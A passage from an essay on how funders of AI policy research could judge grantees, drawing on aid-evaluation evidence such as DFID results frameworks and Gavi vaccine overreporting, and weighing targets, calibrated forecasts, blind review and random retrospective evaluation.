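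Contractors also had a lot of say in their own targets, because DFID often finalised logframes after a programme had begun. This gave them a reason to choose results they could control. ICAI thought logframes had changed from a tool for planning with partners into a tool for enforcing contracts. If the Harbour Institute negotiated its own targets, it would likewise be safer promising eight briefings than promising to find out whether incident reporting works.

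The oddest indicator was in Punjab, in Pakistan, where DFID helped to pay for schools. DFID worked out its share of the education budget and claimed the same share of the pupils. Suppose that it gives £20 million towards a budget of £1 billion, and that the schools have 10 million pupils. It can then claim

(20 / 1,000) × 10 million = 200,000 pupils.

DFID also wanted the province to spend more on education. If the province raises the budget to £1.25 billion, DFID can claim only

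(20 / 1,250) × 10 million = 160,000 pupils.

These figures are invented, but the problem was real. DFID had to lower its reported results because the province had done what it wanted.

Other indicators were too easy to satisfy. A nutrition programme could count a child as "reached" after a single deworming tablet, even if the child was no better nourished. Some contractors told ICAI that, to hit their targets, they had concentrated on people who were easy to reach instead of the poorest. An AI policy organisation makes a similar choice when it writes ten modest proposals instead of two unwelcome ones.

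ICAI thought DFID was very good at influencing policy when it tried, for example in persuading other governments to take malnutrition seriously. None of DFID's results tools recorded this influence. ICAI therefore recommended a framework that would include policy influence and not rely only on numbers. DFID (2015) only partly accepted the recommendation, and ICAI (2018) still listed results management as an outstanding issue.

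ICAI feared that aid staff would neglect policy influence because nobody measured it, whereas critics of AI policy funding worry that researchers may neglect accuracy because funders measure influence instead. Both fears fit the multitask model, in which people shift their effort towards whatever is rewarded.

ICAI relied heavily on what staff and contractors told it, and it had no comparable group of programmes without targets. Its review is good evidence that the targets created bad incentives, but it can't show how much good DFID would have done without them.

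### Comparing agencies with more and less freedom

Dan Honig came closer to making that comparison in *Navigation by Judgment* (2018). He wanted to know whether aid projects go better when field staff can use their own judgement or when headquarters controls them through rules and targets. As he explains in the magazine SSIR, he collected the results of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies in 180 countries over 40 years. He also wrote eight case studies of American and British projects in Liberia and South Africa.

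Field staff often know things they can't prove to their managers. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018), an article that overlaps with the book, gives the example of a youth training project that depends on a friendly minister. An aid worker who sensed that the minister was about to lose his job could start working with career civil servants instead. If she had to ask permission, or meet a target for meetings with the minister, she might not bother.

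The article covers over 9,000 projects in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Honig measured each agency's freedom using surveys that donors and recipients had filled in to monitor the Paris Declaration. An agency scored higher if, for instance, it used the recipient government's purchasing system and didn't make the government buy from the donor's country. Honig also asked aid experts to rate the agencies, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with his scale. He used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was. He measured success by the agencies' own project ratings, which he put on a scale from 1 to 6.

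In simplified form, his model is

success = b1 × unpredictability + b2 × unpredictability × freedom + other factors.

One more point of unpredictability therefore changes a project's expected rating by b1 + b2 × freedom. Honig found that b1 was negative and b2 was positive. All the agencies' projects were rated lower in less predictable countries, but ratings fell less for agencies with more freedom.

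For an agency with as little freedom as any in the data, the predicted project rating was more than half a point lower in a country like Nigeria, which scored 17 on the fragility index in 2014, than in one like Armenia, which scored 7. The average project was rated 4.3, so this is a noticeable loss but not a disaster. In SSIR, Honig describes the performance of agencies that rely on judgement as "remarkably stable" across such countries.

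The results don't show that freer agencies did better overall. A rating of 4 from one agency may not mean the same as a 4 from another, so Honig compared each agency's projects only with its own projects elsewhere. Devpolicy Blog (2018) notes that he measured success by the agencies' own evaluations. Generous ratings wouldn't affect the comparison if each agency was equally generous everywhere, but they would if the freer agencies were especially generous in fragile countries.

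Nine agencies is also a small sample, and the freer ones may differ in other ways, such as having better staff. *Choices, choices*, a review by the International Growth Centre, asks in its subtitle whether agencies should give employees more autonomy or "simply choose them better".

Honig thinks tight control is sometimes better than giving field staff freedom. Staff can be mistaken, prejudiced or corrupt, and some tasks, like baking a cake, go best when people follow the recipe exactly. He expected tight control to do better on tasks that an agency can plan in advance and manage by numbers. Oxfam's *Book Review* says this means that agencies under close political scrutiny can stick to bednets, vaccinations or pouring concrete.

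AI policy research is much harder to plan and measure than pouring concrete. A new government or AI model can make a plan obsolete within months, and no available number shows whether the advice was correct. If Honig's findings apply outside aid, they support giving AI policy researchers a lot of freedom, but this is an extrapolation because his data don't include any research organisations.

His theory also explains why managers keep using targets that do harm. An agency that fears for its budget needs successes to report to its legislature or board, so its managers run projects in ways that produce reportable figures. An AI policy organisation worried about its next grant renewal could manage its researchers the same way, even if its funder never asked for a figure.

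### When governments were paid per vaccinated child

Targets can go wrong even for vaccination if recipients are paid for results they report themselves. In 2000, Gavi, an international alliance that helps poor countries pay for vaccines, started a scheme that paid governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi based the payments on the governments' own figures.

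Stephen Lim and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2008) compared those figures with household surveys. By 2006, governments in 51 countries had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, with a plausible range of 5.7 million to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, Gavi would have owed about $150 million on that estimate. It had paid about $290 million, or around $39 for each additional child.

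Justin Sandefur and Amanda Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, found evidence from African countries that the payments encouraged governments to overreport, though bad record-keeping could explain some of the gap. They compared the rewarded vaccine with the measles vaccine, which earned no such payment, and found signs of overreporting for the rewarded one. Schools also misled their own governments about enrolment after a grant for each pupil replaced school fees, and official figures drifted away from survey estimates.

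The vaccine payments may still have been worthwhile, because millions more children got the vaccine, even if some would have got it without Gavi. Researchers could also find the error, because interviewers had independently asked families about their children's vaccinations. A funder who rewards adopted recommendations has no equivalent survey to show how many of those adoptions a think tank caused.

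### What results frameworks do well

It is hard to show that a project has failed without targets, and targets reveal failure only if somebody independent checks the evidence. TradeMark Southern Africa, a trade programme that DFID paid for, claimed to have met 83 percent of its targets. ICAI checked and found that it had fully met 21 percent, partially met 39 percent, and was severely off track on the remaining 40 percent. If the programme had promised only to "support trade", ICAI would have had much less to check. ICAI also complained that DFID's own annual reviews had not challenged the programme's figures enough.

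Good measurement can also help staff stop things that don't work. In Ethiopia, a British programme to support private businesses cancelled an early project because the first results suggested it would fail. USAID once asked hundreds of Asian farmers whether the agricultural advisers it paid for were useful. A large majority said the advisers weren't, and USAID phased them out.

USAID's next head, Randall Tobias, abolished the office behind the farmers' study while he was introducing 400 standard indicators, a number that later rose to 1,100. The agency collected many more figures but lost its best way of finding out whether its programmes worked. Natsios, who had planned to rebuild the office, thought abolishing it was a serious mistake.

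Figures can also help protect a budget. Natsios worked on disaster relief at USAID around 1990, when the agency's inspector general, Herbert Beckington, was attacking its long-term development projects for delays and poor paperwork. To Natsios's surprise, Beckington left disaster relief alone. Natsios later attributed this to the popularity of relief work, which saved lives quickly and had visible, measurable results. He still wants aid agencies to give politicians simple figures, separate from the detailed analysis that staff need.

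That protection has limits, since the recent American cuts to foreign aid included health programmes. Figures may still help a programme officer defend a grant to a sceptical board, and a funder who stops collecting them will probably find sceptics harder to persuade.

### Ten years of flexible money for think tanks

The Think Tank Initiative took the opposite approach, giving flexible, long-term money and technical support to think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America from 2009 to 2019. It began with 52 organisations and supported more than 40 over the long run. Canada's International Development Research Centre ran it and funded it jointly with the Hewlett and Gates foundations and the British, Dutch and Norwegian governments. They spent over £100 million, or roughly £200,000 a year for each think tank, including the cost of running the programme.

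Peter Taylor, who managed the Initiative, describes its evaluations in *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact* (2022). The think tanks had a lot of freedom but were closely supervised. They filled in a yearly questionnaire about their performance, research and contact with policymakers, and programme staff visited them regularly. The Initiative surveyed senior policymakers about the evidence they needed, and think tanks could get comments on their research from other experts. Some funders also needed a logframe for their own annual reviews.

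Evaluators reported after the first five years and again at the end. The first team collected 65 "stories of change" about how think tanks had influenced policy or developed as organisations. It also found that the funders had never agreed on what success meant. Some wanted governments to receive better evidence, some wanted the think tanks to perform dramatically better, and others mainly wanted them to survive after the funding ended.

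For the second evaluation, the consultancy NIRAS spent almost four years on the programme and studied 13 of the think tanks closely. It sorted their progress into four categories:

- transformational progress, with a critical mass of staff and more, better and broader research
- accelerated change
- consolidation
- survival in turbulent conditions.

Most were in the two middle categories. The evaluators concluded that the think tanks had made extremely good use of the long-term money and that most had become more sustainable. The technical support seems to have worked less well than the funders hoped.

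This is encouraging evidence that think tanks can use flexible money well, but it doesn't show that they do better with it than with targets. The funders discussed studying rejected applicants, but decided it was unrealistic. The Initiative had chosen its grantees through a competition, so they were probably stronger than average to begin with. Taylor had also managed the programme he was describing.

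The funders also decided not to focus on whether think tanks improved people's lives, because they didn't think an evaluation could answer that question. So even with ten years and £100 million, they mostly judged the think tanks by their organisation, research and influence. Taylor does not report whether flexible money made researchers more willing to give governments unwelcome advice, which is what an AI policy funder would most want to know.

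### How AI policy differs from aid

AI policy has more in common with aid for institutions and reforms than with vaccination, but it differs from both.

| | Vaccination | Aid for institutions and reforms | AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anybody check later whether the work was right? | Yes, with surveys and medical research | Partly, by comparing countries over many years | Sometimes for narrow rules, rarely for preventing catastrophes |
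| Who is supposed to benefit? | Particular children | The citizens of a country | Almost everyone, including people not yet born |
| How concentrated is the money? | Many governments and foundations | Many governments and foundations | One funder dominates |
| How quickly do results appear? | Within months or a few years | Often after six years or more | Adoption may take months or years; greater safety may never be visible |

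The first difference matters most. Mistakes in aid can last for years, but somebody has a reasonable chance of finding them. Aid officials could eventually discover that Gavi's figures were too high or that Asian farmers had no use for their advisers. An AI policy funder could find out whether companies obey a reporting rule, but not whether the rule prevented a disaster that had a small chance of happening.

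Aid evaluators can also ask the people who are supposed to benefit. ICAI deliberately avoids calling governments "beneficiaries", even when they receive the money, because the aid is for poor people. In AI policy, officials are the easiest people to ask, but they can only say whether a briefing was useful, not whether the public is safer. If funders treat officials as the beneficiaries, they will reward whatever officials like.

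Having few funders could be good or bad for AI policy organisations. More funders wouldn't necessarily give them more freedom, since Natsios complained that USAID had half a dozen masters who all wanted reports. Coefficient Giving doesn't have to justify its grants to a parliament, so on Honig's theory it should be able to give people freedom more easily than an aid agency can. But its grantees have few other funders to turn to, and may be just as anxious to please it as USAID was to please Congress.

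Finally, aid funders have often been too impatient. The average DFID programme lasted three years, and Natsios complained that USAID's planning horizon had shrunk from ten years to one. When USAID planned a network of health clinics in Afghanistan in 2001, its staff warned Natsios that measurable results would take at least six or seven years, and they were right. By 2008, deaths among children under five had fallen by 26 percent.

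AI policy grants are usually even shorter, but longer grants would solve only part of the problem. A ten-year evaluation is of little use if the most dangerous AI systems arrive in three years, so AI policy funders have to judge much of the research before they can see any results.

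## What could funders reward instead?

Green-Lowe and a grantmaker disagreed about whether funders should publish what they expect from advocacy groups. The grantmaker thought groups would game published targets, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings, while Green-Lowe thought keeping targets unpublished hid bad decisions. Both had a point, but neither publishing targets nor withholding them stops a funder from rewarding a proposal that officials like but is wrong.

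### The argument about published targets

Green-Lowe replied that a funder could score the quality of meetings as well as their number, and keep adding criteria until the total score came close to measuring what it wanted. He compared this to restaurant inspections. Owners who see the checklist in advance may wash their dishes just to pass, but that is fine because clean dishes make food safer and are hard to fake. When he assessed homeless shelters, he counted the people sleeping in beds and also checked that the beds were clean and big enough. He conceded that a billion-dollar grant would tempt people to outwit a one-page checklist, but thought that outwitting a five-page rubric for a million-dollar grant would rarely be worth the trouble.

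Green-Lowe also argued that unwritten judgement hides bias. A grantmaker who likes an applicant can call the project promising without noticing why. To favour the applicant under a written rubric, she would have to award points the project hadn't earned, which Green-Lowe thinks most people who work for charities would find distasteful. He would still let her overrule the total if she explained why in writing. He estimates that paying two people to write and explain rubrics would cost some $600,000, or about half a percent of Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on AI governance.

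Funders could use quality criteria to identify empty meetings. A funder might give points for the seniority of the official, for a request for a second meeting and for evidence that the official used the advice. A group that mostly met interns would score badly, but a group with a mistaken proposal that officials liked would score very well, because a senior official would be glad to hear more and to use it. A restaurant hygiene checklist works because scientists know which habits make people ill, but nobody knows nearly as much about which AI policies prevent catastrophes.

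A funder's rubric needs separate points for sound reasoning. If influence and reasoning are worth ten points each, a welcome but careless proposal might get 9 for influence and 3 for reasoning, while a careful but unwelcome one gets 3 for influence and 9 for reasoning. Both total 12, so the funder has to decide which score matters more. Applicants can see what it decided and which work earns no points, and they may stop doing that work.

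Vague criteria don't solve this, because applicants will study the grantmakers instead. They may find it safer to share a funder's views on how soon dangerous AI will arrive, like the employee in Prendergast's model who guesses what his boss thinks. Vague questions also encourage exaggeration. In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, an applicant who had to explain a project's impact on the world describes an urge to "express far more certainty for far more impact than I believe".

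### Targets with stated probabilities

Lewars wants donors and grantees to agree on indicators in writing. Under this plan, the grantee estimates how likely it is to meet each of a handful of targets. The two sides then score all the targets once a year, including any the grantee missed.

The probabilities make it harder to promise too much or too little. A fundraiser may offer a donor several impressive milestones, but the staff responsible for them may give each only a 20 percent chance. If a group is 95 percent sure of a target, Lewars checks whether the target is worth meeting. He cares less about how many targets a group meets than about its calibration, meaning whether the things it calls 60 percent likely happen about 60 percent of the time.

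He helped a climate advocacy group write a plan like this in 2025. The table uses four of its targets and their probabilities, but the results are invented.

| Target | Stated chance | Assumed result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the energy department's loan subsidy and other funding | 25% | Failed | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 | 60% | Succeeded | 0.40² = 0.16 |
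| Get the PROVE IT Act, on emissions intensity, through the House | 20% | Failed | 0.20² = 0.04 |
| Pass a bipartisan bill to reform permits | 65% | Succeeded | 0.35² = 0.1225 |

The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between forecasts and results, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Here it is

(0.0625 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.1225) / 4 ≈ 0.096.

Lower scores are better. A group that said 50 percent every time would score 0.25. If the climate group had claimed a 90 percent chance for every target, it would have scored 0.41 with the same results.

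Honesty is the best policy under this score. If the real chance is p and the group says q, the squared gap it should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The group can't change the last term by what it says, so it does best by making q equal to p.

However, the score doesn't measure whether the policies are any good. If the permit bill were a terrible idea, the group would still score 0.096. Opponents who campaigned against all four targets and were equally honest about their chances would get the same score.

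A group can also improve its score by choosing predictable targets, because p(1 − p) is small when the result is nearly certain. The expected gap is 0.24 for a target with a 60 percent chance but only 0.0475 for one with a 95 percent chance. Funders who ranked groups by Brier score would encourage safe and probably acceptable targets, so Lewars is right to look at ambition too.

The score also barely penalises nearly hopeless demands. A group that honestly gives a ban on superintelligence a 2 percent chance has an expected gap of only about 0.02. But the funder can't check whether the 2 percent is right. Even if 50 separate demands each had a 2 percent chance, there would be a 36 percent chance that all 50 failed, and the group would then look the same as one with no chance.

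Lewars's plan suits advocacy better than research. One reader of his proposal used AI to draft indicators for research groups such as GovAI and IAPS. The indicators included citations in official documents, invitations to give evidence, requests for briefings, wording in laws and staff placements. All of these measure influence rather than whether the research is correct. Lewars accepts that no monitoring plan can settle whether slowing down AI would be good.

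Lewars thinks a grantee needs about half a day to set up the plan and keep track of its targets. Someone who had done such monitoring inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and much longer when several funders negotiate separate indicators. Lewars agreed that funders should share indicators more. Sharing them would save time, but any distortion the indicators caused would then come from every funder at once.

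### Forecasts about AI itself

Funders could instead reward researchers for accurately forecasting events relevant to their advice, such as whether a company will report a serious incident this year or whether a safety test will miss a dangerous ability. This would reduce the pressure to agree with officials, because researchers' scores would depend on what happened.

The penalty for flattery would be small, though. The researcher whose evidence suggested a 40 percent chance that a safety test would fail, but who said 20 percent to please an official, would raise his expected squared gap only from 0.24 to 0.28. A funder would need many forecasts to notice the difference.

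Such scores can reveal mistakes that matter for policy, but even after several years they may not show a funder whom to trust in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, including experts on particular risks and "superforecasters" with strong records in general forecasting. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups did about equally well overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

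Forecasts about the effects of a policy are harder to score. A researcher might predict that companies would report at least 20 incidents in the first year of a new rule, but nobody can check the prediction if no government adopts the rule. Researchers would therefore build up a record mainly when governments found their proposals acceptable.

Good questions also take time to write. In *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, says a useful set of forecasts for his own project usually takes him at least five to ten hours. Researchers who write their own questions could also pick easy ones, so the funder or an outsider should choose at least some of the questions.

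### Experts who don't know who used the report

A funder could also pay experts to judge a report's reasoning without telling them who wrote it or whether any government used it. This is the most direct way to separate how good a report is from how acceptable it is to officials. Three reviewers each spending two days on a report at $1,000 a day would cost $6,000, or 1 percent of the Harbour Institute's grant.

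If the reviewers all come from the same small circle, researchers will write what that circle likes. Reviewers may also recognise the author, since few people work on a subject like location verification for chips. A funder could include a reviewer from outside the field and one who is likely to disagree with the conclusion, and ask both to judge the argument separately from the recommendation.

Blind review can also reward careful work on questions that don't matter. Someone still has to ask whether an answer would change any decision, as Coefficient Giving already does when it chooses research. It is better to ask before the research starts, when nobody knows whether the answer will be welcome.

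### Longer grants without targets

Core funding removes the targets. This makes sense in the multitask model when nobody can measure the most important part of a job. The Think Tank Initiative and Honig's study of aid give some reason to trust organisations with more freedom, but neither tested whether freedom makes policy advice more candid.

Funders can still choose organisations for their influence when they first award core funding, and the pressure to show influence returns as renewal approaches. An organisation might publish its unwelcome reports early in the grant and spend the last year collecting endorsements. The funder could reduce this temptation by deciding on renewal a year before the money runs out, so that an organisation that loses the grant has time to find another.

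Long grants also make it harder to fund newcomers. A funder that spends $10 million a year on two-year grants, half of which end each year, can redirect $5 million annually. With five-year grants it can redirect only $2 million. This is a serious drawback in a field where a new AI model can change which questions matter.

### Checking a random sample of old grants

Most foundations can't afford to evaluate every grant thoroughly, but they could evaluate a few. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants and a thorough evaluation costs $20,000. Evaluating ten of the grants a few years later would cost $200,000, compared with $2 million for all 100. Evaluators could interview officials, read drafts and ask rival groups who deserved the credit.

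The funder should choose the ten at random, because grantees would otherwise offer their best stories, as British universities do. Each grant would have a 10 percent chance of being evaluated, but an organisation with five grants would have a 41 percent chance of having at least one evaluated. That should discourage false claims. It would do less to discourage convenient research, since evaluators still usually couldn't tell whether the work had helped prevent a catastrophe, and might mistake luck for good judgement.

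Funders have few examples of retrospective grant evaluations to learn from. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what happened to the fund's early grants. He relied on public information and consulted few other people, partly because involving them would have taken much more work. An evaluator using this method would find little trace of confidential advice to a ministry. According to Lewars, even GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its rigour, only began systematic retrospective evaluations in 2025. It found that some grants had done better than its models predicted and some worse.

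Funders would learn more from evaluations if grantmakers recorded their own expectations first. In the Long-Term Future Fund discussion, one participant suggested a quick version in which managers forecast whether a trusted outsider would rate a grant at least 7 out of 10 a year later. This avoids hours of drafting, but the managers would be predicting an opinion, and the outsider may be impressed by the same things they are.

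Some funders have offered to pay for results after the fact. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund*, a wiki page, quotes an example in which a charity pays $75,000 to people who had financed a successful campaign for an animal rights law. The investors bear the risk of failure because the charity pays only if the campaign succeeds. But if success means a new law, the payment is a large reward for an adopted recommendation.

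### Separate money for research, advocacy and disagreement

Funders could give research and advocacy separate budgets, so that they don't have to compare a sound report with a successful campaign. Experts could then judge the research by its reasoning, and people with political experience could judge the advocacy by its influence. Funders would also have to decide openly how much to spend on each, which would address Green-Lowe's complaint that research gets most of the money by default.

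The Survival and Flourishing Fund already divides some of its money by theme. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes twelve recommenders in three tracks, called Main, Fairness and Freedom. A split between research and advocacy would be harder to enforce, because groups that do both could describe a campaign as research. If researchers alone controlled the research budget, they might also fund papers that nobody outside the field needs.

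A funder could also reserve money, perhaps a tenth of its budget, for good research that it expects officials or its own staff to dislike. Averaging its advisers' scores can lead it to reject such research. If three managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored a safe proposal 3, 3 and 3, and a divisive one 5, 5 and −2, the averages would be 3.0 and 2.67. With a threshold of 2.9, the fund would support the safe proposal and reject the divisive one, even though two managers gave it a 5.

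The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to avoid this. Each recommender states how valuable more money would be for each applicant, and an algorithm lets the recommenders take turns allocating money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that all of them are excited about, according to a summary of the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. In 2024 the fund also simulated an extra recommender with the average of everyone's views (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*).

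One enthusiast can be wrong, however. If ten recommenders each have an independent 10 percent chance of mistakenly loving a harmful project, the chance that at least one will is 65 percent. This method is therefore safer for funding divisive research than divisive campaigns, because someone has to believe a bad report before it does damage. Applicants might also exaggerate their disagreement with officials to qualify for the reserved money, so reviewers should ask whether a proposal is right as well as whether it is unpopular.

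### Secrecy, chance and other ways to prevent gaming

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes several methods for designing measures that are harder to game, and the drawbacks of those methods.

The simplest option is to use more measures. This works poorly if people can exploit them all in the same way, and citations, briefings and adoptions can all rise when a proposal is more welcome. In the earlier selection example, acceptability had three times the variance of quality, so a quarter of any lead in influence came from quality. The example can be extended by adding luck to each measure, with four times the variance of quality and independent of the luck in the others.

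| What the funder looks at | Share of a lead that comes from quality |
|---|---|
| One measure of influence | 1 / (1 + 3 + 4) = 12.5% |
| Average of three measures of influence | 1 / (1 + 3 + 4/3) ≈ 19% |
| Average of a very large number of them | Almost 1 / (1 + 3) = 25% |
| One blind review whose errors vary as much as quality does | 1 / (1 + 1) = 50% |

Using more measures of influence reduces the effect of luck on an organisation's score, but not the effect of how acceptable its conclusions are. On these assumptions, one review of the organisation's reasoning, even a fairly unreliable one, is better than any number of influence measures.

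A funder could also keep its measures secret. Manheim thinks this can work when people understand the goal but can't guess the measure, as in an exam with unseen questions. People tend to work out the measure as they notice who gets rewarded, so secrecy works best if the funder uses a measure once and then changes it. But grantees then have to plan without knowing what the funder wants, as Green-Lowe did.

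Choosing the criteria afterwards is a little fairer if the funder announces the possible criteria in advance. For example, the funder might list five measures and let an outside panel drop any that grantees have obviously gamed. But the panel could drop measures to justify a decision it has already made, and grantees would not learn how they had done until the end.

Randomisation means letting chance decide which measures count, or how much. It makes gaming the measures less profitable, but the weights will match the funder's real priorities less well, and an organisation that loses its grant by chance will feel cheated. Its large advantage for AI policy is that a funder could randomly assign different criteria to different grantees, then compare their research to find out whether rewarding influence had distorted it.

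Manheim also suggests setting a standard instead of rewarding the highest score. A funder might require researchers to consult at least three officials who would have to carry out their proposal, and give no credit for a fourth. Researchers would then learn about practical obstacles without having to contact as many officials as possible. Standards can have odd effects, though. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes how airlines responded to a legal limit on crews' working hours by scheduling crews as close to the limit as possible.

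The earlier version discusses in more detail how funders could use measures to diagnose problems instead of to reward results. If a think tank's briefings suddenly stopped, its funder could ask why without threatening the grant. The think tank might have become lazy, or it might have told a minister something true but unwelcome. The think tank would have to trust the funder not to use the figures later to decide its grant. A phonics test introduced in England's schools was good at finding children who needed help with reading, but the authorities were soon using it to judge teachers and schools.

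### How Forethought raised money for unusual questions

Forethought's fundraising shows how these methods might apply to research no ministry has asked for. Forethought's likely topics for 2026 included how to govern space and when people might make deals with AI systems to reduce the risk of a takeover. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) asked for $3.9 million to expand and operate until June 2027, or $2.4 million to continue at its basic level.

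Forethought says on its Manifund page, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, that it had raised $5.2 million in the previous 12 months. Unusual research can therefore attract substantial money without its recommendations being adopted, at least when it has well-known leaders such as the philosopher Will MacAskill. MIRI's conclusions are much less welcome to governments, but its 2025 fundraiser was still its most successful ever. It raised $3.4 million, only 56 percent of its goal, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

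Forethought still offers donors evidence of influence, mostly among people who already care about AI risk. It cites more than 100,000 views of its research, a popular podcast interview, advice to staff at AI companies and its effect on how the careers advice group 80,000 Hours ranks problems. Neel Nanda, who supported a grant, wrote that he hadn't engaged much with the research. He relied partly on the fact that people he respected thought well of it, and on the group's apparent influence at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Donors who decide this way still reward research for being acceptable, though to a different audience.

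One commenter on the Manifund page examined the research itself. He criticised a paper on whether AI could rapidly improve its own software, because its estimate of a key number for computer vision ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. The paper's model predicts an explosion in capabilities only if that number is above a threshold, which falls within the range. He also asked what findings would convince Forethought that a major part of its agenda was wrong. A blind reviewer could raise the same points, and a funder could ask for a written answer to his question before making a grant.

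Forethought names four likely causes of failure: mistakes in the research or in choosing what to study, good ideas that nobody acts on, failure to attract talented people, and being too slow. Only the second is directly about influence. Reviewers could look for mistakes now, and evaluators could check in three years whether the chosen questions had turned out to matter.

### Which methods suit which organisations

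Advocates should have to show more influence than researchers, because changing decisions is their job.

| Kind of organisation | What to reward | How to use measured influence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy group | Worthwhile targets with honest probabilities; claims that survive random checks | As important evidence, alongside the value of the policy | The group picks safe targets, or wins support for a bad policy |
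| Research group that studies specific rules | Sound reasoning in blind reviews; accurate forecasts on narrow questions | As a minimum standard for contact with officials | Reviewers share the same mistaken views |
| Research group that studies neglected long-term questions | Sound reasoning in blind reviews and later evaluations, with core funding in between | For feedback only | The group spends years on questions that don't matter |
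| Training programme | Better careers than those of applicants who narrowly missed a place | Job placements, with evidence of what people did in the job | Former fellows gain influence but give bad advice |
| Group that does both research and advocacy | Each kind of work separately, with different reviewers | For the advocacy grant only | The group describes its campaigns as research |
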